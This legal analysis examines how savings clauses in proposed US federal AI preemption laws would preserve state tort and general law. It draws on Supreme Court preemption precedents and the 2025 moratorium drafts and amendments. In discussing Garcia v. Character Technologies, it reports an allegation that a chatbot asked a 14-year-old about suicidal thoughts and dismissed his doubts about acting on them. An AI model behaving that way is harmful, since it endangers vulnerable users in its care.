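# Savings clauses for state tort and general law in federal AI preemption

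## Federal preemption and how courts read savings clauses

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. A savings clause is a provision in a federal statute that specifies which state laws the statute leaves in force. Savings clauses have become a central issue in US policy on artificial intelligence (AI) because several proposals since 2025 would override state laws written specifically for AI while keeping the older state tort, consumer protection and civil rights laws that apply to everyone. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or selling a defective product, for which the injured person can sue. Most tort law is common law, which judges make by deciding cases.

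If Congress preempts state AI statutes and puts little in their place, people injured by AI products will have to rely mostly on state tort law and other general state law. Whether those laws still apply will depend on a few words in the federal statute and on how courts have read similar words in statutes about cars, boats, pesticides and medical devices.

### Express preemption, conflict preemption and the savings clause

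The Supremacy Clause allows federal law to displace state law that conflicts with it, as Hung notes in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026). Congress can also preempt state laws expressly, by naming in a statute the kinds of state law it overrides. Express preemption does not require a conflict, so a state law can be preempted even if it is sensible, inexpensive to comply with and compatible with federal policy.

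Conflict preemption needs no such provision. A court infers it where state law makes it impossible to comply with federal law, or where state law obstructs a federal purpose. As an example of impossibility, the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that a state could not make a carmaker liable for meeting federal requirements on how a car's windshield is held in place. Obstruction is the looser test because a judge must first decide what the federal purpose was.

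A savings clause exempts some state laws from express preemption. It may or may not also protect them from conflict preemption, and much of the case law addresses that question.

The typical AI proposal, stripped to its core, forbids states to enforce laws regulating AI models or systems and then excepts "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that do not single out AI. Suppose a state requires AI developers to publish safety plans. The duty falls on AI developers as such and on nobody else, so the federal statute displaces it. A state ban on deceptive business practices stays in force, because the same rule covers a company that lies about its chatbot and a dealer who lies about a car's mileage. (Lawmakers and lawyers dispute where "generally applicable" ends, but a plain ban of this kind is the easy case.)

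A negligence suit against a developer whose AI product injured someone also looks like general law, since the duty of reasonable care binds drivers, doctors and toolmakers too. The exception should therefore preserve it, but of these examples it is the most likely to be preempted. A verdict against the developer amounts to a finding that it should have built or labeled its product differently, and a court could treat that finding as a state rule about AI. Even if the preemption provision doesn't cover the suit, a court could still hold it preempted for obstructing a federal purpose.

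### When a tort duty counts as a state "requirement"

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) is the leading authority on whether a preemption provision reaches common law. In 1996 a doctor put a Medtronic balloon catheter into Charles Riegel's diseased coronary artery and inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above its rated limit of 8. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued under New York common law, alleging defects in the catheter's design, labeling and manufacture. Medtronic relied on the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which bar states from keeping in effect any safety requirement for a medical device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

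The Court first held that premarket approval imposes federal requirements. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application, and the maker may not later make changes affecting safety without permission. Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, held that New York's tort duties were also "requirements", because the word includes common-law duties unless Congress indicates otherwise. He reasoned that liability presupposes a legal duty and that damages are a way of governing conduct. He thought a jury's standard was less worth preserving than a legislature's, because jurors see the patient the device hurt but not the patients it helped. Eight of the nine justices voted for Medtronic. Justice Ginsburg dissented, finding it hard to believe that Congress would take away most injured patients' only remedy without saying so. Suits based on a breach of the FDA's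 own rules survived, because the state duty in those suits parallels the federal one.

One passage of *Riegel* bears closely on the AI proposals. The Riegels argued that negligence law is not a requirement "with respect to" devices because it applies to every product. An FDA regulation seemed to support them, since it exempted state "requirements of general applicability", such as electrical codes and the general law of sales warranties. The FDA answered that the regulation did not cover general tort duties, which in its view regulate a device directly. The Court found this explanation "less than compelling", since the same could be true of an electrical code. It still ruled against the Riegels, because nothing in the statute confined preemption to state rules that apply only to devices. It concluded that the regulation could add "nothing to our analysis but confusion".

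The Supreme Court has already rejected the idea behind the AI exceptions once, but that decision has limited reach. The phrase appeared in an agency's regulation, the agency itself read it against the patients, and other parts of the regulation also undercut the patients' reading. A judge would have far less room to reach the same result under a statute that exempts generally applicable law in its own text and names common law as an example. If the statute contains only the bare phrase, a defendant can still argue that it doesn't save common law claims.

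In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court applied *Riegel*'s reasoning to pesticide labels in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The federal pesticide statute forbids states to impose "any requirements for labeling or packaging in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, is not likely to cause cancer, and had approved a label without the warning. The Court held, seven to two, that the statute expressly preempted Durnell's claim, and called *Riegel* "dispositive".

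By then nobody in the case disputed that tort duties are state requirements, only what federal law required. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, argued in dissent that the pesticide statute itself requires adequate warnings, so Missouri's duty to warn added nothing to it, and that the EPA's approval of one label creates no requirement. Most lower courts had agreed with that position. The majority replied that this reading of the statute was too general, because federal law required Monsanto to use the approved label and the jury's verdict would have required a different one. For AI, the ruling would matter most if Congress set up a federal body to review individual models or safety plans and barred different state "requirements". A developer that had passed review could then cite *Monsanto* against a negligence suit claiming that it should have done more.

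Six weeks earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026) had helped the injured party on much the same premise. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck veered off an Illinois road and hit his stationary tractor-trailer. His suit accused C.H. Robinson, the broker that arranged the shipment, of negligently hiring a trucking company that federal regulators had rated as deficient. A 1994 statute preempts state law "related to a price, route, or service" of truckers and brokers, but an exception preserves "the safety regulatory authority of a State with respect to motor vehicles". The exception does not mention tort law, common law or lawsuits.

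The Court held unanimously that the savings clause preserved the claim. Everyone agreed that common-law duties of care are part of how a state regulates safety, so the only question was whether a claim about hiring a trucking company is one "with respect to motor vehicles". The Court read "with respect to" as "concerning" and found the question easy. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, thought the case was close and called the phrase "somewhat elastic". He gave weight to how little federal law regulates the safety of brokers' hiring choices, because preemption would have left almost nothing in place of the tort suit.

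*Riegel* and *Montgomery* both treat an award of tort damages as a way of governing conduct. On that view, tort claims are preempted by a provision that preempts state requirements but preserved by an exception for state regulatory authority. *Montgomery* shows that a savings clause can preserve tort claims without naming common law. But the federal appeals courts had split on the point, and Montgomery, whose case has a 2019 docket number, did not get the Supreme Court's answer until 2026.

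### When a saved claim fails anyway

*Geier*, the airbag case, is the main reason a savings clause that names common law may still fail to preserve tort suits. In 1992 Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and was seriously injured. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she and her parents sued Honda under District of Columbia tort law for leaving it out. The federal auto safety statute barred any state "safety standard" not identical to the federal one on the same point. It also had a savings clause, which provided that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law".

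The U.S. Supreme Court gave that clause real but limited effect. It reasoned that Congress must have thought there were some tort suits to save, so the ban on state safety standards did not expressly preempt common-law claims. But the Court also held, by five votes to four, that the clause "does not bar the ordinary working of conflict pre-emption principles". It read the words about compliance as removing only the defense that obeying the federal standard automatically clears a company under state law. Those words did not protect a suit that worked against the standard's purpose.

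In Geier v. American Honda, the majority concluded that Geier's suit conflicted with the aims of the federal rule. The Department of Transportation had deliberately given carmakers a choice among airbags, automatic belts and other passive restraints, phased in starting with 10 percent of 1987 cars. Drivers had rebelled against an earlier device that kept a car from starting until they buckled up, and the department feared a similar backlash if it required airbags in every car at once. A tort duty to install airbags would have ended the choice and the gradual start. Geier's claim would have survived if the department had set only a federal floor, a minimum standard that lets states require more. The Court gave the example of a suit over missing antilock brakes, which could proceed because the federal brake rule was only a minimum.

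The dissenters argued that the savings clause should at least put a special burden on a company claiming conflict preemption. The majority refused, and added that courts had repeatedly declined to read savings clauses broadly where this would upset a federal regulatory scheme. It conceded that Congress could write a statute that tolerates such conflicts, but held that the auto safety statute did not do so.

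Later cases limited *Geier*'s effect on savings clauses. In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same steps to the same clause and reached the opposite result. The federal standard let carmakers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for certain rear seats, but this time preserving the choice was not an important federal objective, so a suit over the missing shoulder belt could proceed. A federal rule therefore does not preempt a state suit merely because it gives manufacturers a choice; someone has to show that the government considered it important to preserve that choice.

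A federal decision not to regulate something does not necessarily preempt state law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued the maker of an outboard motor after his wife, Jeanne Sprietsma, was killed in a 1995 boating accident. The motor had no propeller guard, and the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards in 1990 but decided against it. The federal boat safety statute preempted any state "law or regulation" not identical to a federal one, as *No state action for lack of propeller guard* noted when the Illinois Supreme Court ruled for the company. The statute also had a savings clause, set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's brief in the case, under which compliance "does not relieve a person from liability at common law or under State law". The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Illinois ruling. It read "law or regulation" to mean statutes and rules, not common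 law, and held that declining to require propeller guards was not the same as deciding that states must not require them.

*Sprietsma* is the closest precedent for an AI statute that preempts state AI laws without setting a federal standard. Under such a statute, a negligence suit would have little federal regulation to contradict. A developer could still argue that Congress meant to free AI from all state burdens, including tort suits, but an express savings clause for tort law would be good evidence against that argument.

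In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a state-law claim over a drug label that the FDA had approved. Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinic injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by IV push, and a Vermont jury found that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. The federal drug statute had no express preemption provision for prescription drugs, and a 1962 amendment preserved state law except where there was a "direct and positive conflict". The Court found no such conflict because FDA rules allowed the company to strengthen its warning without waiting for approval, so it could have complied with both federal and state law. Monsanto, by contrast, could not lawfully have added a cancer warning on its own under the majority's reading of the EPA's rules in that case.

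The Court in *Wyeth* also rejected the argument that Congress wanted the FDA to have the last word on drug labels. Two separate opinions matter for AI. According to the Federalist Society's summary, Justice Breyer pointed out that the FDA may issue regulations that preempt tort claims, though no such regulation was at issue. If he is right, a tort claim that survives when Congress passes an AI law can fall years later, when an agency issues regulations under it. Justice Thomas objected to ever striking down state law for obstructing purposes not stated in a statute's text.

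### What the cases ask of a drafter

A drafter who wants negligence suits to survive should therefore name common law and tort in the savings clause, which would remove most of the uncertainty about whether they are preempted. Without that language, if the statute preempts state "requirements" for AI, a court could follow *Riegel* and read the word to include common-law duties. Preempting a state "law or regulation" is safer after *Sprietsma*, but a court could still read those words to include common law, especially if the surrounding text points to uniformity.

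Under *Geier*, a provision that compliance "does not exempt" a company from liability is not enough to prevent conflict preemption. Congress could instead provide that any federal AI standard is only a floor, or that tort claims survive even where they obstruct the statute's purposes. The Court has conceded that Congress has the power to do so. But the second provision would let a jury punish a developer for a choice that a federal agency had deliberately left open, and a sponsor who seeks national uniformity may prefer to let the courts decide whether such claims are preempted.

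### Two forerunners from 2024

Before Congress turned to AI, a privacy bill had tried naming the state laws that would survive preemption. The American Privacy Rights Act, a draft that Senator Maria Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers released in April 2024, would have replaced the states' general privacy statutes with one national law. It listed the kinds of state law it would preserve, including consumer protection laws of general applicability, civil rights laws, contract and tort law, and data breach notification rules. Naming tort law addresses the problem in *Riegel*, since no court could say Congress was silent on it. But a defendant can argue that Congress deliberately omitted any law missing from such a long list.

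The bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence discussed preemption in its December 2024 report but did not draft a clause. It described preemption as a tool that Congress could use in several ways, by setting a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not, and warned that the subject was complex and definitions would need care. It recommended a study of the federal and state rules that already applied to AI in different sectors. Within five months, House members were debating a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws.

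## The 2025 moratorium and its exception for general law

The moratorium appeared in May 2025 in the Republican tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. An early text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* (2025), would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. It defined automated decision systems to include any process built on statistics or "data analytics" whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision. A bank's formula for scoring loan applicants would probably qualify.

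An exception followed under the heading "rule of construction". States could go on enforcing a law that met these conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or to help people deploy it.
- Its primary purpose and effect is to streamline licensing, permits, zoning, procurement or reporting so that people can adopt AI more easily.
- It imposes no substantive requirement on AI, including "civil liability", unless the requirement comes from federal law, or from a generally applicable law that imposes it "in the same manner" on non-AI systems with comparable functions.
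- It imposes no fee or bond unless the charge is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

A state law had to meet all of the exception's conditions because they were joined by "and". State negligence law might pass the test for general law, but no court developed it to promote AI or speed up zoning, so it could still fall outside the exception.

The House revised the provision before passing *H.R. 1* on May 22. The passed version merged the two conditions about promoting AI with an "or", so a state law could meet the merged condition by either removing obstacles or streamlining permits. It kept the "and" between that condition and the ones on general law and fees, so a law still had to meet all of them to qualify for the exception.

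They also added an exception for any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". The word "or" separated this exception from the others, so a law could qualify under it alone, whether the law was general or specific to AI. A state could have kept an AI rule in force by making violations a crime, while its ordinary negligence law remained in doubt.

David Brody, a civil rights and technology lawyer, argued within days of the vote that almost no civil law could meet all of the exception's conditions, because one requires special treatment of AI and another requires equal treatment (*The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech*, 2025). This is slightly too strong. A statute that only cuts permit times for data centers would qualify, because it imposes no requirement on AI. But Brody is right that, read literally, the words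 "generally applicable" preserve almost no general law.

A court also could not simply read "and" as "or", because, as Brody noted, any state law without a fee or bond would then qualify for the exception, including most of the AI statutes that the moratorium was meant to stop.

### How the House text would have treated *Garcia*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is an example of the kind of tort suit at stake. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Her complaint alleges that he had talked for weeks with a chatbot that asked about his suicidal thoughts and then dismissed his doubts about acting on them. The trial judge let most of the suit proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

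If the House text had become law while the suit was pending, Character.AI could have asked the court to dismiss it. The moratorium barred enforcement, not just the passage of new laws, and had no exception for pending cases.

Garcia's best reply would have been that a private lawsuit is not a state enforcing a "law or regulation". In *Sprietsma*, the boat propeller case, the Supreme Court read those words to mean statutes and rules rather than common law. Brody argued that a private suit does count as state enforcement, citing *New York Times v. Sullivan*, where the Court applied constitutional limits to a state libel suit between private parties. Character.AI could also have cited *Riegel* for the view that tort duties regulate conduct. The House text listed "civil liability" among the requirements that a preserved law could not impose on AI unless the requirement met the test for general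 law. Including civil liability would make little sense if the moratorium never reached it, so Character.AI probably had the stronger argument.

Garcia would then have needed the exception, but Florida tort law doesn't exist to promote AI, as the exception required. Even if a judge overlooked that condition, Garcia would still have had to meet the "same manner" test by showing that Florida imposes the same duty on non-AI systems that do what a companion chatbot does. The closest match is perhaps an older chat program with scripted replies, but Character.AI could answer that fixed replies are not comparable to weeks of improvised conversation. A friend or a counselor is closer in function, but the text compared AI with other "models and systems", not with people.

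The result would then depend on how a court reads the exception when no comparable system exists. The exception might fail, because it covers only requirements that the state actually imposes on comparable systems. A judge could instead read "in the same manner" as a ban on unequal treatment, so that a duty of care that applies to every product would pass. The second reading fits the phrase "generally applicable" better, though it strains the grammar. The criminal-law exception would not have helped, since Garcia was suing for damages.

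### Whether the exception preserved anything

*Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a memo by Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee, concluded that the exception saved nothing. It argued that AI usually replaces a person rather than another machine, so there is often no comparable non-AI system. Where comparable software does exist, it would probably count as AI too under the bill's broad definitions.

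This is a good objection to the "same manner" test, but it does not show that the test could never be met. The memo claimed, for example, that a company could program cars to drive 90 miles an hour through a school zone. But an ordinary car does a comparable job and is subject to the same speed limit, so a judge could easily have found that the requirement was imposed in the same manner. The memo's conclusion was still close to correct for the House text, but the stronger reason for it is the word "and" in that text, which the memo did not discuss.

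Supporters said that the moratorium had never threatened common-law remedies. In *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, published at the end of June, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, listed "court-based common law remedies" among the generally applicable laws that the moratorium exempted, along with civil rights law, product recall powers and bans on unfair and deceptive practices. It said that new wording on the point only clarified "what was already true".

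The R Street Institute had been less certain about the House provision. Its explainer, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, listed as a key question whether the ban reached only laws aimed at AI or also general laws that affect AI incidentally. It suggested that courts might choose the narrower reading if they found the language ambiguous, because they often presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law. That prediction is reasonable, but injured people would have had to litigate to test it.

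The two sides were also describing different drafts. The Democrats' memo reproduced the early House text, while R Street defended a Senate version that named common law and had dropped the "same manner" test for general law.

### The Senate text and the broadband money

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, released the first Senate version on June 5. The advocacy group TCAI reproduced the text in full in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). The exception now covered requirements imposed under "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". The comparison with non-AI systems remained only for fees and bonds, so Garcia would no longer have needed to find a non-AI equivalent of a companion chatbot.

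The "and" between the conditions remained, so on a literal reading tort law still had to have the purpose of promoting AI to be preserved. But a judge would have found that reading much harder to accept once the text gave common law as an example of what it preserved. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) pointed out that the Senate version also omitted the exception for criminal penalties.

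The Senate version made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband grants instead of a direct ban. Cruz later described it as a voluntary pause for states that took a share of a new $500 million fund. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the text still put the whole $42 billion broadband program at risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought a court would most likely agree with Cantwell's reading.

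The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* also addressed the worry about general law, stating that the program would not affect a participating state's "tech-neutral laws", such as consumer protection and intellectual property law. This assurance would not have satisfied senators whose states had passed laws with AI in mind.

### The Blackburn-Cruz amendment

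Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted the moratorium to exempt state laws on child sexual abuse material and Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Tennessee passed the act, which protects people's voices and likenesses, in response to AI imitations of recording artists. On June 29 Blackburn and Cruz agreed on new wording, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*.

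The amendment cut the pause to five years. It also put "or" between the condition about promoting AI and the one about general law, so a general law no longer had to promote AI to be exempt. For tort law, this was an improvement on every earlier version, though the public debate was almost entirely about other parts of the text.

The exception for "a generally applicable law or regulation" now listed examples: laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness, as well as "a body of common law". A new condition after the list required the law to be one "that may address, without undue or disproportionate burden," AI models and systems in order to "reasonably effectuate" its broader purposes.

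If the condition that a law not burden AI unduly or disproportionately applied only to common law, the last item on the list, the ELVIS Act would have been exempt as a law protecting a person's voice. If it applied to the whole list, the Act would also have had to meet that condition. Courts sometimes apply a condition at the end of a list only to the words just before it, which would have favored Tennessee.

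Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, thought the condition governed the whole list. They relied on the comma after "common law", which separates the condition from the last item. They added that applying the condition only to common law would be odd, because a general body of law is unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, while a statute like the ELVIS Act easily could. The grammar also supports their reading. The list, which begins with "such as", interrupts the sentence. Without it, the exception covers a generally applicable law that may address AI without undue burden, and the listed items are examples of such a law.

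On that reading, the amendment might not have protected the ELVIS Act, the law Blackburn most wanted to protect. Arnold and Bullock argued that the act almost exclusively targets AI systems and their outputs, and that AI companies bear nearly all of its effect. A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) made the same argument in a letter to Senate leaders on June 30. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, thought that many laws against AI harms necessarily burden AI disproportionately.

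Tennessee would have had an answer to the critics, because the amendment did not say what a burden had to be "disproportionate" to. The critics compared the burden on AI with the burden on everything else, but a court could have compared it with the purpose of the law, which the same sentence mentions. A rule against cloning a singer's voice may fall mostly on AI companies and still burden them no more than protecting singers requires. No one could have been confident in June 2025 which comparison a court would choose.

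A suit like *Garcia* would have had a stronger claim to the exception, because the amendment named common law and the ordinary duty of care does not single out AI. A developer could still have argued that a large verdict was an undue burden, but the wording referred to the burden of "a body of common law" rather than that of a single judgment.

### Who would have had to prove the burden

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect...*, Cantwell made the stronger claim that the new condition would require states, school districts, parents and consumers to prove that a law did not unduly burden a technology company. The coalition's letter also said that the amendment required states to prove this.

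The amendment described which laws states could still enforce but did not assign the burden of proof, leaving that to the courts. Preemption is ordinarily a defense, so a company would have had to raise it. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, expected companies to raise preemption when a state sued them, or to go to federal court first and ask for a ruling that the state could not enforce its law.

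Cantwell's prediction did have some basis. Courts often require whoever relies on an exception to show that it applies, and a judge might have treated the savings clause as such an exception. States that took the new money would also have had to certify to the Commerce Department that they were complying with the pause, and could have lost the money if they were not. A cautious attorney general might have dropped a case rather than risk losing the grant. But a certification to a federal agency is not a burden of proof in court, and parents would not have had to certify anything.

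Cantwell's release also left out the comma after "common law" and the commas around "without undue or disproportionate burden" when quoting the exception. The omissions make the condition appear to apply only to common law, the reading that would have spared the child safety laws she was trying to defend.

### The opposite worry

R Street did not think the burden condition would undercut the exception, but expected the exception to allow too much, because states would find "creative ways to contort" it and regulate AI without calling it that. A legislature could, for instance, drop the term "AI" from a chatbot bill and apply it to "any software that converses with minors". The duty would formally cover both old and new software but fall almost entirely on AI companies.

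A sponsor of preemption would want a burden condition partly because an exception for generally applicable law without one would encourage states to disguise AI rules as general law. A test of actual burden would catch many of these rules, but it would also catch laws that nobody had disguised, as critics complained. Congress could have made the test narrower, but any test based on a law's effects will sometimes reach a law that its author considered general.

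The exception was hard to apply to some existing state laws. Illinois had amended its Human Rights Act, a general civil rights statute, to forbid employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. Haykel judged that the moratorium would probably void the amendment because it expressly restricted AI, even though the Act applied to every employer. Cantwell pointed to state robocall laws, including one in force in Arkansas since 1981. She argued that these laws were not generally applicable because they restrict automatic dialing systems but not people who dial by hand. On that reading, a law could fall outside the exception even if the legislators who wrote it had never thought about modern AI.

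### Blackburn's withdrawal and the vote

The compromise lasted about a day. Late on June 30 Blackburn said that "the current language is not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", CFO Dive reported. She joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole section, and Cruz withdrew the compromise. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Cruz voted for removal, and only Senator Thom Tillis voted against it, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*.

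The wording of the exception probably contributed to the collapse of the deal. Blackburn had negotiated protection for named laws, and within a day lawyers and advocacy groups were arguing that the burden condition removed that protection. Her objection to "the current language" fits that explanation, but her stated reason was broader. Without a federal privacy framework, she said, the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to FGS Global (2025). Neither remark mentions the burden condition, so its influence on her is inferred from the timing.

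The evidence is weaker for the other 98 votes. Axios (2025) reported that Republican opponents valued the AI regulations their states already had and disliked the threat to popular internet grants. A clearer exception for tort law would not have addressed either objection. Senators Ron Johnson and Josh Hawley had announced their opposition before the compromise existed. The Senate also never voted on the Blackburn-Cruz wording, because the amendment struck the underlying ten-year version, which its sponsor had stopped defending. The lopsided count is good evidence that the moratorium had lost its support, but we can infer little from it about senators' views on preserving general law.

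## Redrafting the exception after the Senate vote, July 2025 to spring 2026

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from one bill, but the moratorium's supporters soon tried again. In September 2025 Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced a five-year moratorium as a standalone bill, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Its main exception repeats the May House text almost word for word, including the "and" between the conditions, so read literally, it preserves almost no tort or consumer protection law.

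*Baumgartner Introduces Bill to Codify Trump Executive Order* (2025), from the congressman's office, described the bill as a pause on "new" state mandates that would preserve "basic consumer protection laws". But the bill bars states from enforcing existing laws as well as new ones, and it never mentions consumer protection. Its clearest exceptions are for criminal law and for a state's own use of AI. A closing section preserves "other authorities otherwise provided by law", which might have covered civil suits, but it makes an exception for the section containing the moratorium. A plaintiff like Megan Garcia would have been no better off under this bill than under the House text.

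### The argument that existing law is enough

A state that cannot write AI rules still has laws against fraud, discrimination and negligence. Supporters of preemption argued that these laws already cover most of what people fear from AI, so a pause on new rules would leave little unprotected.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that a law aimed at a harm applies to whatever tool causes it, so it adapts to new technology more easily than a statute about one technology. Courts have already sanctioned lawyers for filing briefs with citations made up by AI, without needing an AI statute. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers, issued a notice about AI that created no new duties and referred firms to the existing ones. Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said in 2023 that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on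 the books".

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, argued in his Hyperdimensional newsletter post *Be It Enacted* that AI companies lack the protection of Section 230, a 1990s federal statute that shields internet platforms from much of the liability for what their users post. He said common law therefore applies to AI companies in a way it never did to most internet services. He thought existing liability law would work well for the next few years, though Congress might eventually have to change it a great deal.

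Opponents answered in November 2025, when House Republicans were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) argued that states respond to new harms faster than Congress does, and wanted a federal floor that states could exceed. A week later, the attorneys general of 36 states and territories wrote to congressional leaders. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* lists state laws they wanted to keep, including those on deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and disclosure that a person is dealing with AI. According to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*, they also said that a ban would stop them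 from enforcing laws they already had.

General law deals poorly with several of the harms on that list. Minnesota and Texas ban certain political deepfakes shortly before an election, and a defamation verdict a year later would come too late to affect the result. A tenant who pays an extra $40 a month because landlords share a pricing algorithm has little reason to hire a lawyer. An attorney general could sue for all the tenants, but only if some law clearly forbids the practice. An applicant who never learns that software rejected her cannot sue over its mistakes, which is one reason for disclosure laws. Most of the 20 states with broad privacy statutes also let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions, a right with no equivalent in tort law.

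Suits under general law can also face defenses that its supporters underrate. In a comment titled *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, Colorado's attorney general writes that social media companies invoked Section 230 when states sued them over harm to children's mental health. An AI company could try the same defense, even if Ball is right that it fits AI less well.

The attorneys general did give some evidence for the other side. In December, 42 of them threatened AI companies with civil and criminal action unless the companies adopted "adequate safeguards", according to Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs*. Alvarez says few of the states' AI protections had taken effect by then, so the threat must have rested largely on general law.

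Supporters therefore have a strong case where AI seriously injures an identifiable person who can sue, but a much weaker one where harms are small, widespread or hidden from the people who suffer them. Cato's examples from financial regulation also concern national rules, which a ban on state law would not affect, so they show that existing rules can apply to AI but not that a state's existing rules would survive preemption.

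The Cato Institute described the moratorium proposals as covering only laws whose "primary purpose" is to regulate AI, but neither the House text nor Baumgartner's bill has that limit. Both use the phrase in the exception, for laws that promote AI. Cato also made a useful suggestion, to let states amend old statutes to cover AI without turning them into AI laws. Utah made a similar amendment when it extended its definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

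### What "generally applicable" covers

A preemption bill that preserves existing state law has to identify that law, and most proposals do so with the phrase "generally applicable". In an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Bullock (2025) found very little agreement among experts on what the phrase means. The only settled point is that it excludes laws that single out AI, so the exception would almost certainly not cover California's SB 53, which imposes transparency duties on companies that build the most advanced models.

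Bullock identified two harder kinds of law. One is a law that a legislature passed because of AI but wrote in neutral words, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The other is an older law, written without AI in mind, that burdens AI more than other technology. For example, if a state has long required lenders to explain every refusal in plain language, a loan officer can comply in a minute, but a company whose neural network made the decision may struggle to comply at all.

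A judge who looks only at a law's wording would preserve both the ELVIS Act and the lending rule, one who considers the legislature's purpose would preserve only the lending rule, and one who compares burdens might preserve neither. Ordinary negligence law easily passes the wording and purpose tests, but a developer could argue that it fails the burden test because one flaw in a widely used model can produce thousands of claims.

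Courts usually settle such questions by looking at how earlier courts read the same phrase. The institute's researchers found some preemption cases about "generally applicable" laws, but none that helped much with AI. In *Riegel*, the balloon catheter case, for example, the FDA counted electrical codes as general requirements. No legislature had passed those codes because of balloon catheters, so the Court did not have to decide whether a neutrally worded law with a specific target still counts as general. Bullock expected extensive litigation and conflicting rulings, with a clear answer some years away at best.

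### Ball's draft statute

Ball tried to reduce the uncertainty by preempting much less. In the autumn of 2025 he published a draft bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), which would have Congress declare tort law "better suited than static regulations" to governing AI. Developers that spend at least $1 billion on advanced AI research over three years would have to publish their safety policies. Those with 25 million monthly users, or with a language model designed primarily for children, would generally have to publicly describe how they intend their models to behave.

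In exchange, for three years no state could adopt or enforce a law imposing "new substantive obligations on AI developers" in these areas:

- algorithmic pricing
- algorithmic discrimination
- disclosure about AI systems, including their limitations and safety assessments
- mental health, including compulsive use and the risk of self-harm

Even in these areas, the bar applies only to the extent that the obligation regulates how developers build, train, evaluate or release models. Hyperdimensional explained that a state could still regulate how therapists or schools use AI.

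The savings clause preserves "State laws of general applicability" and state laws on the use or deployment of AI. It names consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal and privacy law but does not name tort or common law, although the draft's opening statement of purpose does. A proviso withdraws this protection from any law that places duties on developers in building, training, evaluating or releasing a model.

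#### Whether a negligent-training claim would survive

Suppose a teenager harms himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot, and his parents sue the developer for carelessly training the model to keep users engaged regardless of the harm. Under *Riegel*'s reasoning, a verdict for the parents would impose a duty on the developer concerning how it trains the model, so the proviso would remove the claim from the savings clause.

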